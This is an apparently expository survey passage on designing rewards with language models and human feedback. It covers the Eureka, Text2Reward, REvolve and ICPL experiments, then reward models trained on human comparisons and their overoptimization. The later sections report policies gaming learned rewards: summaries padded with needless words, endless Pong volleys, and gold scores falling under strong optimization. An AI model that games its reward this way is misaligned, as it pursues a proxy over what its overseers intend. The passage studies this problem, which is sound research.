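Ma and colleagues tried this on their humanoid with two changes to Eureka. GPT-4 wrote one reward program per round instead of 16, and a person's comment replaced the automatic reward reflection. They kept the comments colloquial so that writing them would require no expertise.

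| Program | Main changes to the reward | How the humanoid moved | What the person asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward velocity, minus penalties for energy use, joints at their limits and falling | A forward squat jump | Something that resembles forward running |
| 2 | New rewards for alternating legs and an upright torso, and a penalty for having both feet off the ground | A "duck walk", with alternating legs but a very low torso | Upright running |
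| 3 | Double weight on the upright torso, a reward for height, and a penalty for a torso height below 1.0 | Hopping on one foot | Upright running |
| 4 | New penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation; both height terms gone | Not described | The low-torso penalty back |
| 5 | The low-torso penalty restored | A safer and more stable gait, according to Ma and colleagues | Nothing further |

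A search guided by forward speed might have kept the squat jump, the duck walk or the hop, but the person rejected each in a sentence or two. GPT-4 filled in the details, such as that running involves alternating legs and that a torso below a height of 1.0 is too low.

The fourth comment is about the code rather than the gait. While dealing with the hopping, GPT-4 dropped the penalty it had added to stop the duck walk. The person must have noticed this in the program or in GPT-4's summary of it, because the videos would have shown the problem only once the duck walk came back.

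Parts of the code also fail to do what GPT-4 intended. The penalty for having both feet off the ground uses two numbers from the agent's observations. Judging by the observation code that the paper prints for this humanoid, these are forces at joints, not force sensor readings, which come later in the list. The reward for alternating legs is the difference between two joint positions at a single moment, so a humanoid could collect it without alternating by keeping one joint bent and the other straight. Those joints may not even be in the legs, since the first few joints in the paper's list for a similar humanoid in another simulator are in the abdomen.

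The changes in gait may therefore have come from the terms that did work, such as the one for torso height, or from ordinary variation between training runs. This uncertainty is less of a problem because the person judged each new gait, not the explanation for it.

### The user study

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with human comments and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's original best reward. The students had varying familiarity with reinforcement learning and were not involved in the research. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower.

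Twenty answers can show which video viewers prefer, but they give only a rough estimate of how many prefer it. An exact two-sided test rejects an even split at the 5% level only if at least 15 of the 20 answers favor the same video. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar viewers who prefer that video is 51% to 91% if the split is 15 to 5, and 68% to 99% if it is 18 to 2.

These intervals cover only differences between viewers. All 20 students watched the same two policies on one task, and one of the policies came from a single series of four comments. Another person's comments, or the same comments with a new training run, might have produced a worse gait. Ma and colleagues' claim that the gait is safer and more stable is their impression from watching it, and none of the four comments mentions safety or stability.

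The comparison suggests that comments can greatly reduce the computation needed. Eureka's original reward was the best of up to 400 programs, while the reward guided by comments was the last of five. But Eureka selected its original reward for speed, so it isn't surprising that people judging by eye often preferred the other one.

A useful control would have been to ask GPT-4 for upright running with alternating legs from the start, with no later feedback. If that had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from a fuller task description, not from watching the behavior. I suspect it would help but fall short, since few people would think to rule out a duck walk before seeing one.

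### Comments in Text2Reward

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar loop. GPT-4 writes a reward program, a policy trains on it, and a user watches videos of the result. The next prompt contains the old program, along with the user's description of what the robot did and advice on how to improve it.

Even without comments, the system did well on six movements for which no expert had written a reward, including a backflip by a one-legged robot. Xie and colleagues watched 100 rollouts of each movement and judged 94% to 100% of them successful. A written task description is therefore sometimes enough to produce a good reward for a task with no metric.

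One of the six instructions was to make a four-legged robot, the Ant, lie down, and 98% of those rollouts counted as successes. But the instruction did not specify which way up the robot should lie. In a separate test, a user who disliked the first result wrote that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next policy made the robot lie the way the user wanted. A success rate for lying down could not have revealed this problem, because both positions count as lying down.

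The main test of comments was a harder task, in which a robot arm places one cube on another and lets go. Xie and colleagues gave two rounds of comments on programs that GPT-4 had written with or without an example reward from another task, using three samples of each kind. The success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% for the programs written with an example. The others improved less, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the programs' lower initial quality. This suggests that comments help more when the initial reward is already reasonable, although three samples of each kind is a small number.

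In the published example, the arm stacked the cube but kept holding it. The reward was 5 per step for a stable stack after release, but the arm received about 3 per step while still gripping the stacked cube. The user wrote that the robot should release the cube. GPT-4 raised the two rewards to 10 and about 5, so letting go added about 5 per step instead of about 2. The arm then succeeded some of the time.

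The second comment was "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably." It identifies no fault, and "denser reward" is a technical term for a reward that gives feedback more often. Xie and colleagues intended the method for people with no background in programming or reinforcement learning, but they wrote the comments themselves, and this one reflects their expertise. GPT-4 added several new terms to the reward, including a bonus of 3 for releasing a stable stack. The robot can never receive this bonus because the program has already returned its 10 points by then.

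The cube task also has a success metric, and the users could see the learning curve as well as the video, so it shows that comments can help a reward function R produce a higher F. Only the Ant test, a single case, concerns a gap between the measure of success and what the user wanted.

### Starting from a human-written reward

People can also supply their own reward program for the search to improve, as with the kettle. Ma and colleagues first removed unused variables from the human-written reward and listed its components separately, then used it in place of GPT-4's first attempt.

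Another task in this test is to throw an object from one hand to the other. With d for the object's distance from its goal and θ for its angle from a target orientation, GPT-4 changed the reward as follows:

$$e^{-10d - 0.2\theta} \;\longrightarrow\; e^{-12.5d - 0.1\theta}$$

GPT-4 described its edit as making the reward more sensitive to rotation and leaving the distance term alone, but the edit halved the weight on rotation and raised the weight on distance. The success rate went from 33% to 64%, presumably in part because F checks only the distance. The task description does not mention orientation, so the designers may not have cared about it. If they did, the rotation term in their reward was the only record of that, and the search weakened it.

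The two published examples fit Ma and colleagues' view that people are better at choosing variables than at combining them, since GPT-4 kept the same variables and changed only the weights and formulas. Booth and colleagues' finding that experts often chose bad values for just four numbers also fits this view. But the designers may seem less skilled partly because they tried far fewer combinations than Eureka does.

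Eureka still uses the task metric F to choose among revisions of a human-written reward, so that reward does not replace F either. Supplying a human-written reward helps when the designer has a good metric but a mediocre reward.

### What a comment adds to a score

The comment on the duck walk made clear that the torso should be higher. A score of 4 out of 10 would not have shown GPT-4 whether to change the legs, the torso or the speed.

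Automatic reward reflection also gives some reasons, but mostly about components already in the program, while a person can mention something the program omits. The second program had no term for torso height, so statistics about its components could not have directly shown that the torso was low.

A comment rarely specifies how large a change should be. Given "The torso is very low", GPT-4 has to choose both a minimum height and a penalty. Too large a penalty could produce a humanoid that stands still, which the person would discover only after another training run.

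Comments also do not rank candidates. If one humanoid has a low torso and another hops on one foot, accurate comments on both do not establish which is the better starting point. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by writing only one program per round, but their loop then had to continue from each new program even if it was worse than the last. For example, it is debatable whether hopping on one foot was an improvement on the duck walk.

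### Vague comments and limited time

A vague comment can still work when the language model's general knowledge supplies the missing detail. For example, "forward running" was enough for GPT-4 to suggest alternating legs. That knowledge is less likely to help with personal taste, or with a skill that people seldom describe in writing.

People may also disagree about what to ask for. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for whether a robot completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it moved naturally. They agreed about very bad movement. Of 73 naturalness ratings for walking and crawling humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73. On robot-arm tasks, they were highly confident in only 60% of naturalness ratings on one benchmark and 47% on the other. Comments are therefore probably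 more dependable early on, when the faults are obvious, than once the behaviour is nearly right.

The time a person spends giving feedback depends on the number of candidates. If watching a video and writing a comment takes two minutes, the four comments on the humanoid would take eight minutes. Commenting on all 80 candidates in an ordinary Eureka run would take 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the 400 candidates from five runs would take more than 13 hours. The person also has to wait for training. In the simulator that Xie and colleagues used for stacking cubes, each policy took between half an hour and 10 hours to train, depending on the task.

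Choosing a candidate first and commenting only on that one would take less work. The Gran Turismo system does this, using a vision-language model to choose, while REvolve has people compare rollouts and adds their checkbox comments to the prompt. Both systems still need a judgement about which rollout is better, which a comment on a single rollout does not provide.

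## Human comparisons as the score for reward functions

If people watch two rollouts and choose the better one, their choices can rank the candidates in place of a fitness function F. Researchers used human judgement this way long before language models could write reward code.

### Human ratings in evolutionary search

Evolutionary computation searches for good designs by giving each candidate in a population a fitness score, then altering or combining the high scorers to produce new candidates. In the interactive version, a person's rating is the fitness score. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2002) surveys about 250 papers on the method, starting with Richard Dawkins's 1986 work breeding insect-like figures on a computer. One use is adjusting hearing aids, because only the wearer knows how an aid sounds. The wearer listens to several settings and rates them, and the program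 breeds new settings from those rated highly.

The main technical constraint is fatigue. People can view many pictures at once, but they have to judge sounds and moving images one after another and remember them. Populations therefore have to be small, and Takagi puts the practical limit at 10 or 20 generations. One picture-making system showed 20 images per generation, so its user would see 200 to 400 images within that limit. Researchers tried to reduce the work by predicting ratings, or in one case by asking for a person's input only once every 100 generations.

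Inconsistent ratings mattered less, and in simulations they had almost no effect on the outcome. Takagi explains that such searches need little precision, because if a person can't tell two results apart, either will do.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Ratings on a fixed scale work poorly when candidates improve over several rounds, because someone who gives 8 out of 10 to the best of a poor first batch has little room to score later ones higher. In REvolve, the reward search by Hazra and colleagues, people therefore judge only which of two rollouts is better.

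The search still needs a number for each policy. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every policy i a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

The Elo system, familiar from chess, is the same model on a different scale. If σ is a policy's rating and $p = 10^{\sigma/400}$, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_j - \sigma_i)/400}}$$

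In REvolve's final driving test, a human driver had a rating of 1586, REvolve's best policy 1575, and the best policy from a human-guided version of Eureka 1499. The gap of 11 points between the human and REvolve implies that viewers would prefer the human about 52% of the time. The gap of 76 points between REvolve and Eureka implies a preference for REvolve of about 61%. (Strictly, these are average scores in which a tie counts as half a win.)

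The model assumes that one number can describe each policy. If viewers preferred a fast car to a smooth one, the smooth car to a cautious one, and the cautious car to the fast one, no set of ratings could represent their preferences.

In REvolve, every policy starts at 1500, and each comparison changes its rating by

$$\sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(S - E_A)$$

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $E_A$ is the score that the Elo formula predicts. A win over an equal opponent is worth 16 points, and a win over a stronger one is worth more.

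These settings make the ratings noisy. If the human driver and REvolve were compared once more and REvolve won, it would gain about 16 points and the human would lose as many, reversing their order. More comparisons do not remove the noise, because later results move the ratings as much as early ones do. By a rough calculation, a policy's rating against evenly matched opponents keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 50 points.

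Hazra and colleagues do not report how many comparisons went into the final ratings. It would take about 80 direct comparisons to distinguish a 61% preference from an even split at the usual 5% level, and nearly 4,000 to distinguish the human's lead over REvolve from one. It would therefore be fairer to call the human and REvolve indistinguishable on this test.

### How REvolve searches

REvolve uses these ratings to breed reward programs:

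1. GPT-4 Turbo receives a task description and a list of the available variables. The researchers renamed the variables and left out the simulator's name, so that the model could not simply recall a published reward. It writes 16 reward programs, and REvolve assigns each at random to one of 13 sub-populations.
2. Each program trains one policy.
3. Ten evaluators each judge 20 pairs of videos, which last 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better video or call a tie, and tick boxes for aspects of the behaviour that were satisfactory or needed improvement.
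4. The Elo system turns the choices into ratings. Evaluators also compare new policies with those from earlier generations, which keeps all the ratings on one scale.
5. To make a new program, REvolve picks a sub-population, favouring those with high average ratings, and then picks parents within it, favouring high individual ratings. Half the time, GPT-4 *mutates* a single parent by changing one reward component. Otherwise it performs a *crossover*, which combines the best components of two parents. The prompt includes the evaluators' comments and statistics from training.
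6. The new program joins the sub-population if its rating is at least the sub-population's average.

REvolve runs for seven generations of 16 programs and returns the highest-rated policy. Unlike Eureka, it keeps weaker programs that may contain a useful component. It also divides the programs into sub-populations, with occasional migration between them, which is meant to stop one early success from taking over.

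In a test on the driving task, mutation and crossover together did better than crossover alone, and mutation alone did worst. The choice of 13 sub-populations is odd, however, because if 16 programs go into 13 groups at random, about eight groups start with fewer than two programs, too few for crossover.

In one published mutation, GPT-4 revised a driving reward after evaluators commented that they were satisfied with the car's speed, turns and lane keeping but not with its steering. The reward included a bonus for smooth steering that shrank exponentially with s/0.1, where s is the variation in recent steering actions. GPT-4 replaced s/0.1 with its square, so the bonus shrinks less for small corrections and more for large ones. This matches the explanation in GPT-4's output.

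REvolve's seven generations require 1,400 judgements. If evaluators watch the two videos in each pair one after the other, that is about 27 hours of viewing, or about 15 minutes per policy, far less than the BASALT judges needed. Each policy appears in 25 comparisons on average. After that many, a policy whose true rating is 1600 would typically be rated only about 1570, give or take 50 points, so some good programs will be dropped and some mediocre ones kept. These errors do less harm in a search that keeps many candidates than in one that keeps a single winner.

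Training the policies takes longer than getting human comparisons. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours to train on 16 high-end graphics processors, so a full run takes about two weeks.

### What new evaluators preferred

Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on three tasks: driving through a simulated neighbourhood, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand. They ran both REvolve and Eureka in two versions. In the human-guided version, people supplied the ratings and comments. In the automated version ("Auto"), a hand-written fitness function selected the candidates, and the prompt contained only training statistics.

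Evaluators who had not taken part in the search then compared the best policies from each method. The ratings are relative to the other policies in the same column.

| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human-guided | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka Auto | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
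| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Most of the gaps are small compared with the noise, but human guidance gave a higher rating than automated guidance in all six comparisons (two search methods on three tasks). If human guidance made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 64 times. The true probability is somewhat higher because the comparisons share tasks and evaluators. REvolve also beat Eureka in all six comparisons with the same kind of guidance. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later tested only the automated variant of REvolve.

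These results warrant caution for two reasons. Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds because training was so resource-intensive. The new evaluators also watched the policies that the search had selected, whereas Eureka's final test used new policies trained on the winning rewards. A high human rating therefore shows that the policy is good, but it is weaker evidence about the reward that produced it.

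### Hand-written scores for tasks that resist measurement

Hazra and colleagues chose the three tasks because good behaviour in them is supposedly hard to quantify. Despite their chicken-and-egg objection to searches that need a fitness function, they wrote one for each task and used it for their main results:

| Task | Hand-written fitness function | REvolve's best | REvolve Auto's best |
|---|---|---|---|
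| Driving | Average of a speed score and a score for staying near the route, with a penalty for collisions | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid | Average forward speed, or 0 if it falls within 1,000 steps | 5.67 | 4.71 |
| Robot hand | 1 for opening the door within 50 steps, falling to 0.5 at 400 steps, and 0 for failure | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Surprisingly, the human-guided version scored higher on all three, although only the automated version used these functions to choose its candidates. The evaluators' comments may have helped GPT-4 more than the statistics alone did. Hazra and colleagues suggest something similar for the humanoid and the hand, where the automated feedback contained little detail. But the human-guided version both replaced the score and added comments, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the comparisons themselves helped. A version with human ratings and no comments would have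 separated the two effects. With only two seeds, luck could also explain part of the gap, especially on driving.

These results show that people's choices did not reduce measurable performance. They also suggest that human comparisons can replace a metric in tasks that have a reasonable one, which is useful to know before relying on comparisons in tasks that don't.

The fitness functions cannot show that the evaluators contributed knowledge that is hard to put into a formula, because F measures only what a formula can express. If F captures good driving, the driving task did not need human judges, and if it does not, a high score on F is no evidence of good driving. The driving prompt even included an instruction for GPT-4 to keep the speed between 9.0 and 10.5 metres per second, which is the target range in the fitness function. Door opening is easy to measure, since the task description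 asks for the door to be open as fast as possible and F counts the steps.

That leaves the new evaluators' ratings as the main evidence for the tacit part of the task. These ratings avoid the circularity, but the new evaluators saw the same kind of video clip as the first group, so both groups would miss a fault that rarely shows up on video.

Hazra and colleagues also trained new policies on the winning rewards in two unfamiliar environments. In the first, which had a different landscape but similar traffic, the car trained on REvolve's reward drove for an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps before the episode ended, compared with 759 for Eureka's and 710 for the expert-written reward. This is good evidence that REvolve's reward carries over to a new environment.

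The second environment had much more traffic. A human driver completed all 1,000 steps, while REvolve's car lasted only 135 on average before it crashed or broke a speed limit. Eureka's lasted 99. But the fitness function made REvolve's car look almost as good as the human, with scores of 0.68 and 0.75, presumably because it averages over the steps the car actually drove. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the car's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a better reward would not fix.

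### What the winning reward programs contain

REvolve is meant to turn implicit human knowledge into explicit reward code, but the winning programs, which the paper prints in full, show little sign of that knowledge.

The humanoid's reward has three terms. One grows with forward speed, and one penalizes a torso that is too high or too low. The third, for orientation, is never larger than 0.0125 per step, while the speed term is about 0.76 at the speed the humanoid reached. The function therefore rewards little more than speed without a fall, as the hand-written fitness function does. The prompt included a request for more human-like movement, but no term refers to the legs, the arms or the gait. If the evaluators preferred this humanoid for its gait, they were choosing a policy that happened to run well, and the reward code does not encode that preference.

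The driving reward appears to contain a mistake. Let v be the car's speed and s a speed score, equal to 1 − |v − 9.75|/1.75 inside the target range and −1 outside it. The reward for speed is

$$\frac{2}{1 + e^{2s}}$$

This falls as s rises, so the sign in the exponent seems to be wrong. A car at the ideal speed of 9.75 gets 0.24, while a car outside the range gets 1.76. The program caps the total reward at 1, so a car travelling at 8.5 metres per second gets the maximum at every step unless it crashes, regardless of its steering or position on the road. The fitness function allows speeds up to 1 metre per second below the range and gives full credit for speed at 8.5, so the mistake may not have lowered the score much. Evaluators could hardly see the difference on video either. The robot hand's reward has a similar but much smaller error, which slightly penalizes the hand for being close to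 the door handle.

Hazra and colleagues prefer reward programs to neural networks trained on comparisons partly because people can read programs, which they consider important for uses such as driving. Anyone who checks the formula can indeed find the mistake. But no step in the loop requires anyone to read the code, and rating videos is not a substitute for reading it.

### Showing the model good and bad examples

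REvolve needs ten people per generation, but the loop in *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) needs only one. In ICPL, short for in-context preference learning, the language model learns what the person prefers from examples in its prompt.

In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six working reward programs, and each is used to train a policy. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. The next prompt contains the programs behind those two policies, labelled as a good and a bad example, with their training statistics and an instruction to build on the good program and not on the bad one. It also contains statistics for the winners of earlier rounds and another language model's description of how each winner differs from the previous one. It contains no score from a task metric. At the end, the person chooses among the five winners.

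Yu and colleagues count this as 49 comparisons. Each of the five rounds takes nine, five to find the best of six videos and four to find the worst of the remaining five, and the final choice takes four more. In practice, the person watches 30 videos and makes 11 selections.

They first simulated the person by using each task's fitness function to pick the best and worst programs. The baselines were three earlier methods, PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, which train a neural network on the comparisons and use it as the reward. The table shows PEBBLE, usually the strongest of the three on these tasks. Each figure is the best of five experiments.

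| Task | PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL, simulated person | ICPL, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (running) | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid (running) | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand (turning an object) | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand (turning an object) | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |
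| Quadcopter (hovering) | −1.19 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |

Of the nine tasks, two were very easy, and all the methods tied on them. On the other seven, ICPL with 49 comparisons beat all three earlier methods with 15,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30.

Most of this advantage comes from what GPT-4 already knows. In the "no feedback" condition, GPT-4 wrote 30 programs per experiment from the task description and the environment's source code, without any preferences. On all seven tasks, the best of these programs also beat the earlier methods trained with 15,000 comparisons. The earlier methods had no task description or source code, so they had to learn from the comparisons that running means moving forward. The factor of 30 is therefore a fair measure of the work saved on tasks that a language model understands, but a poor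 measure of how efficiently ICPL learns from each comparison.

A better measure of that is the gain over GPT-4 with no feedback, which is 40% for the Shadow Hand, 29% for the Ant, 11% for the humanoid and 5% for the Allegro Hand. Results varied a good deal between experiments, so the smaller gains may be noise. It is also unclear whether the bad example helps. When the prompt already left out the history of earlier winners, removing the bad example too improved the result on four of the seven harder tasks and worsened it on three.

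ICPL also did about as well as a version of Eureka with the same number of programs and access to the fitness scores. This suggests that a search can work without numerical scores if it is given the best and worst candidates. It does not show that human judgement is as good as the fitness function F, because F was also used to choose the examples for ICPL.

### Trials with real people

Yu and colleagues then asked five volunteers to judge the videos for the five tasks in the table. Scores with the volunteers' feedback were higher than the no-feedback scores on all five tasks, though only slightly for the humanoid and the Allegro Hand, and were mostly a little lower than scores with a simulated person. These trials used a newer model, GPT-4o, so the volunteers alone do not account for the difference from the simulated trials.

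One humanoid trial shows the kind of mistake people make. The six policies in the first round had speed scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer correctly ruled out two humanoids that mostly spun around and saw that two others were slow. The remaining two ran in slightly different directions. The volunteer judged speed by how soon a humanoid left the picture, and chose the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. In the fourth round, the volunteer again chose the second-fastest. Still, the scores of the chosen policies rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over the five rounds, which fits Takagi's observation that this kind of search tolerates noisy ratings.

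Some tasks were unsuitable for human judges. The researchers left out one in which a four-legged robot had to follow random velocity commands, because viewers could not tell from the video whether it was following them. A fitness function can score that task easily, so people and formulas fail on different tasks. The experiments were also slow because each round required several hours of training. An experiment took two to three days, with about half an hour of judging.

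The last trial is the most relevant to tasks without a metric. Yu and colleagues asked for a humanoid that would "jump like a real human". The most common result was a hop, with one leg lifted and the other pushing off. This hop would have satisfied a metric for height above the ground, but in the first round the volunteer instead chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping.

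Of another 20 volunteers, 17 preferred this jump to the best one GPT-4 had produced without feedback. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar viewers who would agree is 62% to 97%. This is a stronger test than Eureka's user study, in which the competing humanoid came from a search for speed. Here both methods had the same instruction, and the one without feedback had 180 programs to choose from, against 36 for ICPL. But the viewers again saw only one result from each method, and the published example is a trial that succeeded.

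The reward code for the jump also contains little of what the volunteer wanted. GPT-4 kept the same four terms in each round (upward movement, sideways movement, contact force and leg joints) and mostly adjusted constants. No term specifically rewards jumping with both legs. The leg term is highest when the joints are near their neutral position, and by the fifth round bending any of them lowers the reward, although the humanoid learned to bend both legs. The volunteer may have influenced the result mainly by choosing videos. Anyone reusing the reward on another robot would have to train on it several times and ask people to judge the jumps again.

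## Training a reward model on human comparisons

REvolve and ICPL use people's choices to rank reward programs. An older method uses the choices to train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict which behaviour people would prefer. An agent then trains with those predictions as its reward. PEBBLE and the other two baselines in ICPL's experiments work this way. For language models, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a standard stage of training.

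### Learning a reward from short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that the current reward model predicts.
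2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices so far.

The reward model, $\hat r$, gives a number to each step of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the scores of two clips, A and B, into a predicted probability $\hat P$ that the person prefers A. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the choices:

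$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu_A \log \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log \hat P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and one half if they called the clips equal, and $\mu_B$ is $1 - \mu_A$. If the network scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the person will choose A. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if they choose A and 1.31 if they choose B, so confident mistakes change the network most.

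Christiano and colleagues refined the method by averaging the outputs of three networks and assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They also asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, though on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which was hidden from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave more credit for partial progress. On a task with a four-legged robot, comparisons from people worked better than those from the simulated judge, apparently because the people were told to prefer clips in which the robot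 stood upright. On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 human comparisons per game gave mixed results. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

### The backflip

The researchers then tried tasks that had no reward function. In one, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright after each. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

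OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) sets this beside a reward that the team wrote by hand in two hours:

$$\text{reward} = b \,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1w + 0.05s)$$

where b is how fast the robot rolls backwards, h its height, w the work its joints do, and s its backward speed. A robot trained on this formula also managed a backflip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the learned version.

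That is the opinion of the team that made both, based on one example of each. The hand-written formula also worked, which weakens the claim that a backflip is beyond hand-written rewards. In the later Text2Reward experiments, GPT-4 wrote a successful backflip reward for a one-legged robot from a written instruction alone. The case for comparisons on this task therefore depends on how the flip looks, but nobody asked independent viewers to judge that, whereas Eureka and ICPL did for their humanoids.

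### Summaries and word overlap

Language researchers had a similar problem with summaries. ROUGE, a standard metric, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a summary that a person wrote. ROUGE takes little compute, but it can give a low score to a good summary that uses different words and a high score to one that uses the same words to make a false claim.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. The loss has the same form as for the clips, except that the network scores a summary y of a post x as a whole. They then trained a language model on the reward

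$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The second term is a KL penalty, which discourages summaries that the original model would have been unlikely to write. It is there partly to keep the summaries similar to those on which the reward model trained.

People preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for summaries from a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human-written ones. Some of the gain came from the summaries being longer. Correcting for length lowered the figure for the largest model trained on feedback by about 5 points, to roughly 65%.

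ROUGE became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched human preferences on about 57% of pairs from the imitation models but only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward models matched human preferences on 62% of those harder pairs. Stiennon and colleagues also optimized for each measure by generating many summaries of a post and keeping the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

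The reward model was a better target, but it also failed when policies optimised it too strongly. The researchers trained policies against an early version of it with weaker and weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. With the weakest penalty, the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's preferences.

### Why a reward model is another fixed metric

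Once its training ends, a reward model is a fixed metric, like ROUGE. It scores each summary the policy writes, and no person checks the score. The reward model learned from human comparisons, but the policy trains on the reward model's predictions about summaries that nobody has compared. Those predictions are a proxy for human intent, as forward speed was for Eureka's humanoid.

Zeng and colleagues point out that comparisons do not in general determine a unique reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the same amount to the score of every summary of one post changes neither the predicted choices nor which summary scores highest.

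The errors that matter occur where comparisons are scarce. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) note in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that the data do not directly constrain the model there, and that a policy in training will favour answers the model overrates. The summary model had at least one error of this kind. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time but the largest reward model did so only 62.6% of the time, so a policy could raise its score by adding needless words.

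Christiano's team saw a more extreme case in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. Early clips presumably showed many lost points and few winning shots, so the comparisons contained little evidence that winning shots were good. When people kept comparing clips throughout training, they could judge the volleys too.

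### How true quality rises and falls

Tracing this decline in detail with human judges would take a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

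They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, these curves fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. A larger α means a faster early gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

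As a made-up example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. Because the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would require choosing from about 200 billion. Nothing comparable slows the divergence in reinforcement learning, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

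Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. The fall in the gold score shows that the proxy's error is not just independent, normally distributed noise, because with only that kind of noise, more selection always helps.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early, and did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It also concerns a penalty on different answers, not the penalty on different states that helped in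 Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations.

The gold model was more consistent than people are and had the same basic design as the models that learned from it, so the exact curves may not apply to human judges. The general shape probably does, because Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall when people did the judging.

### More comparisons and larger models

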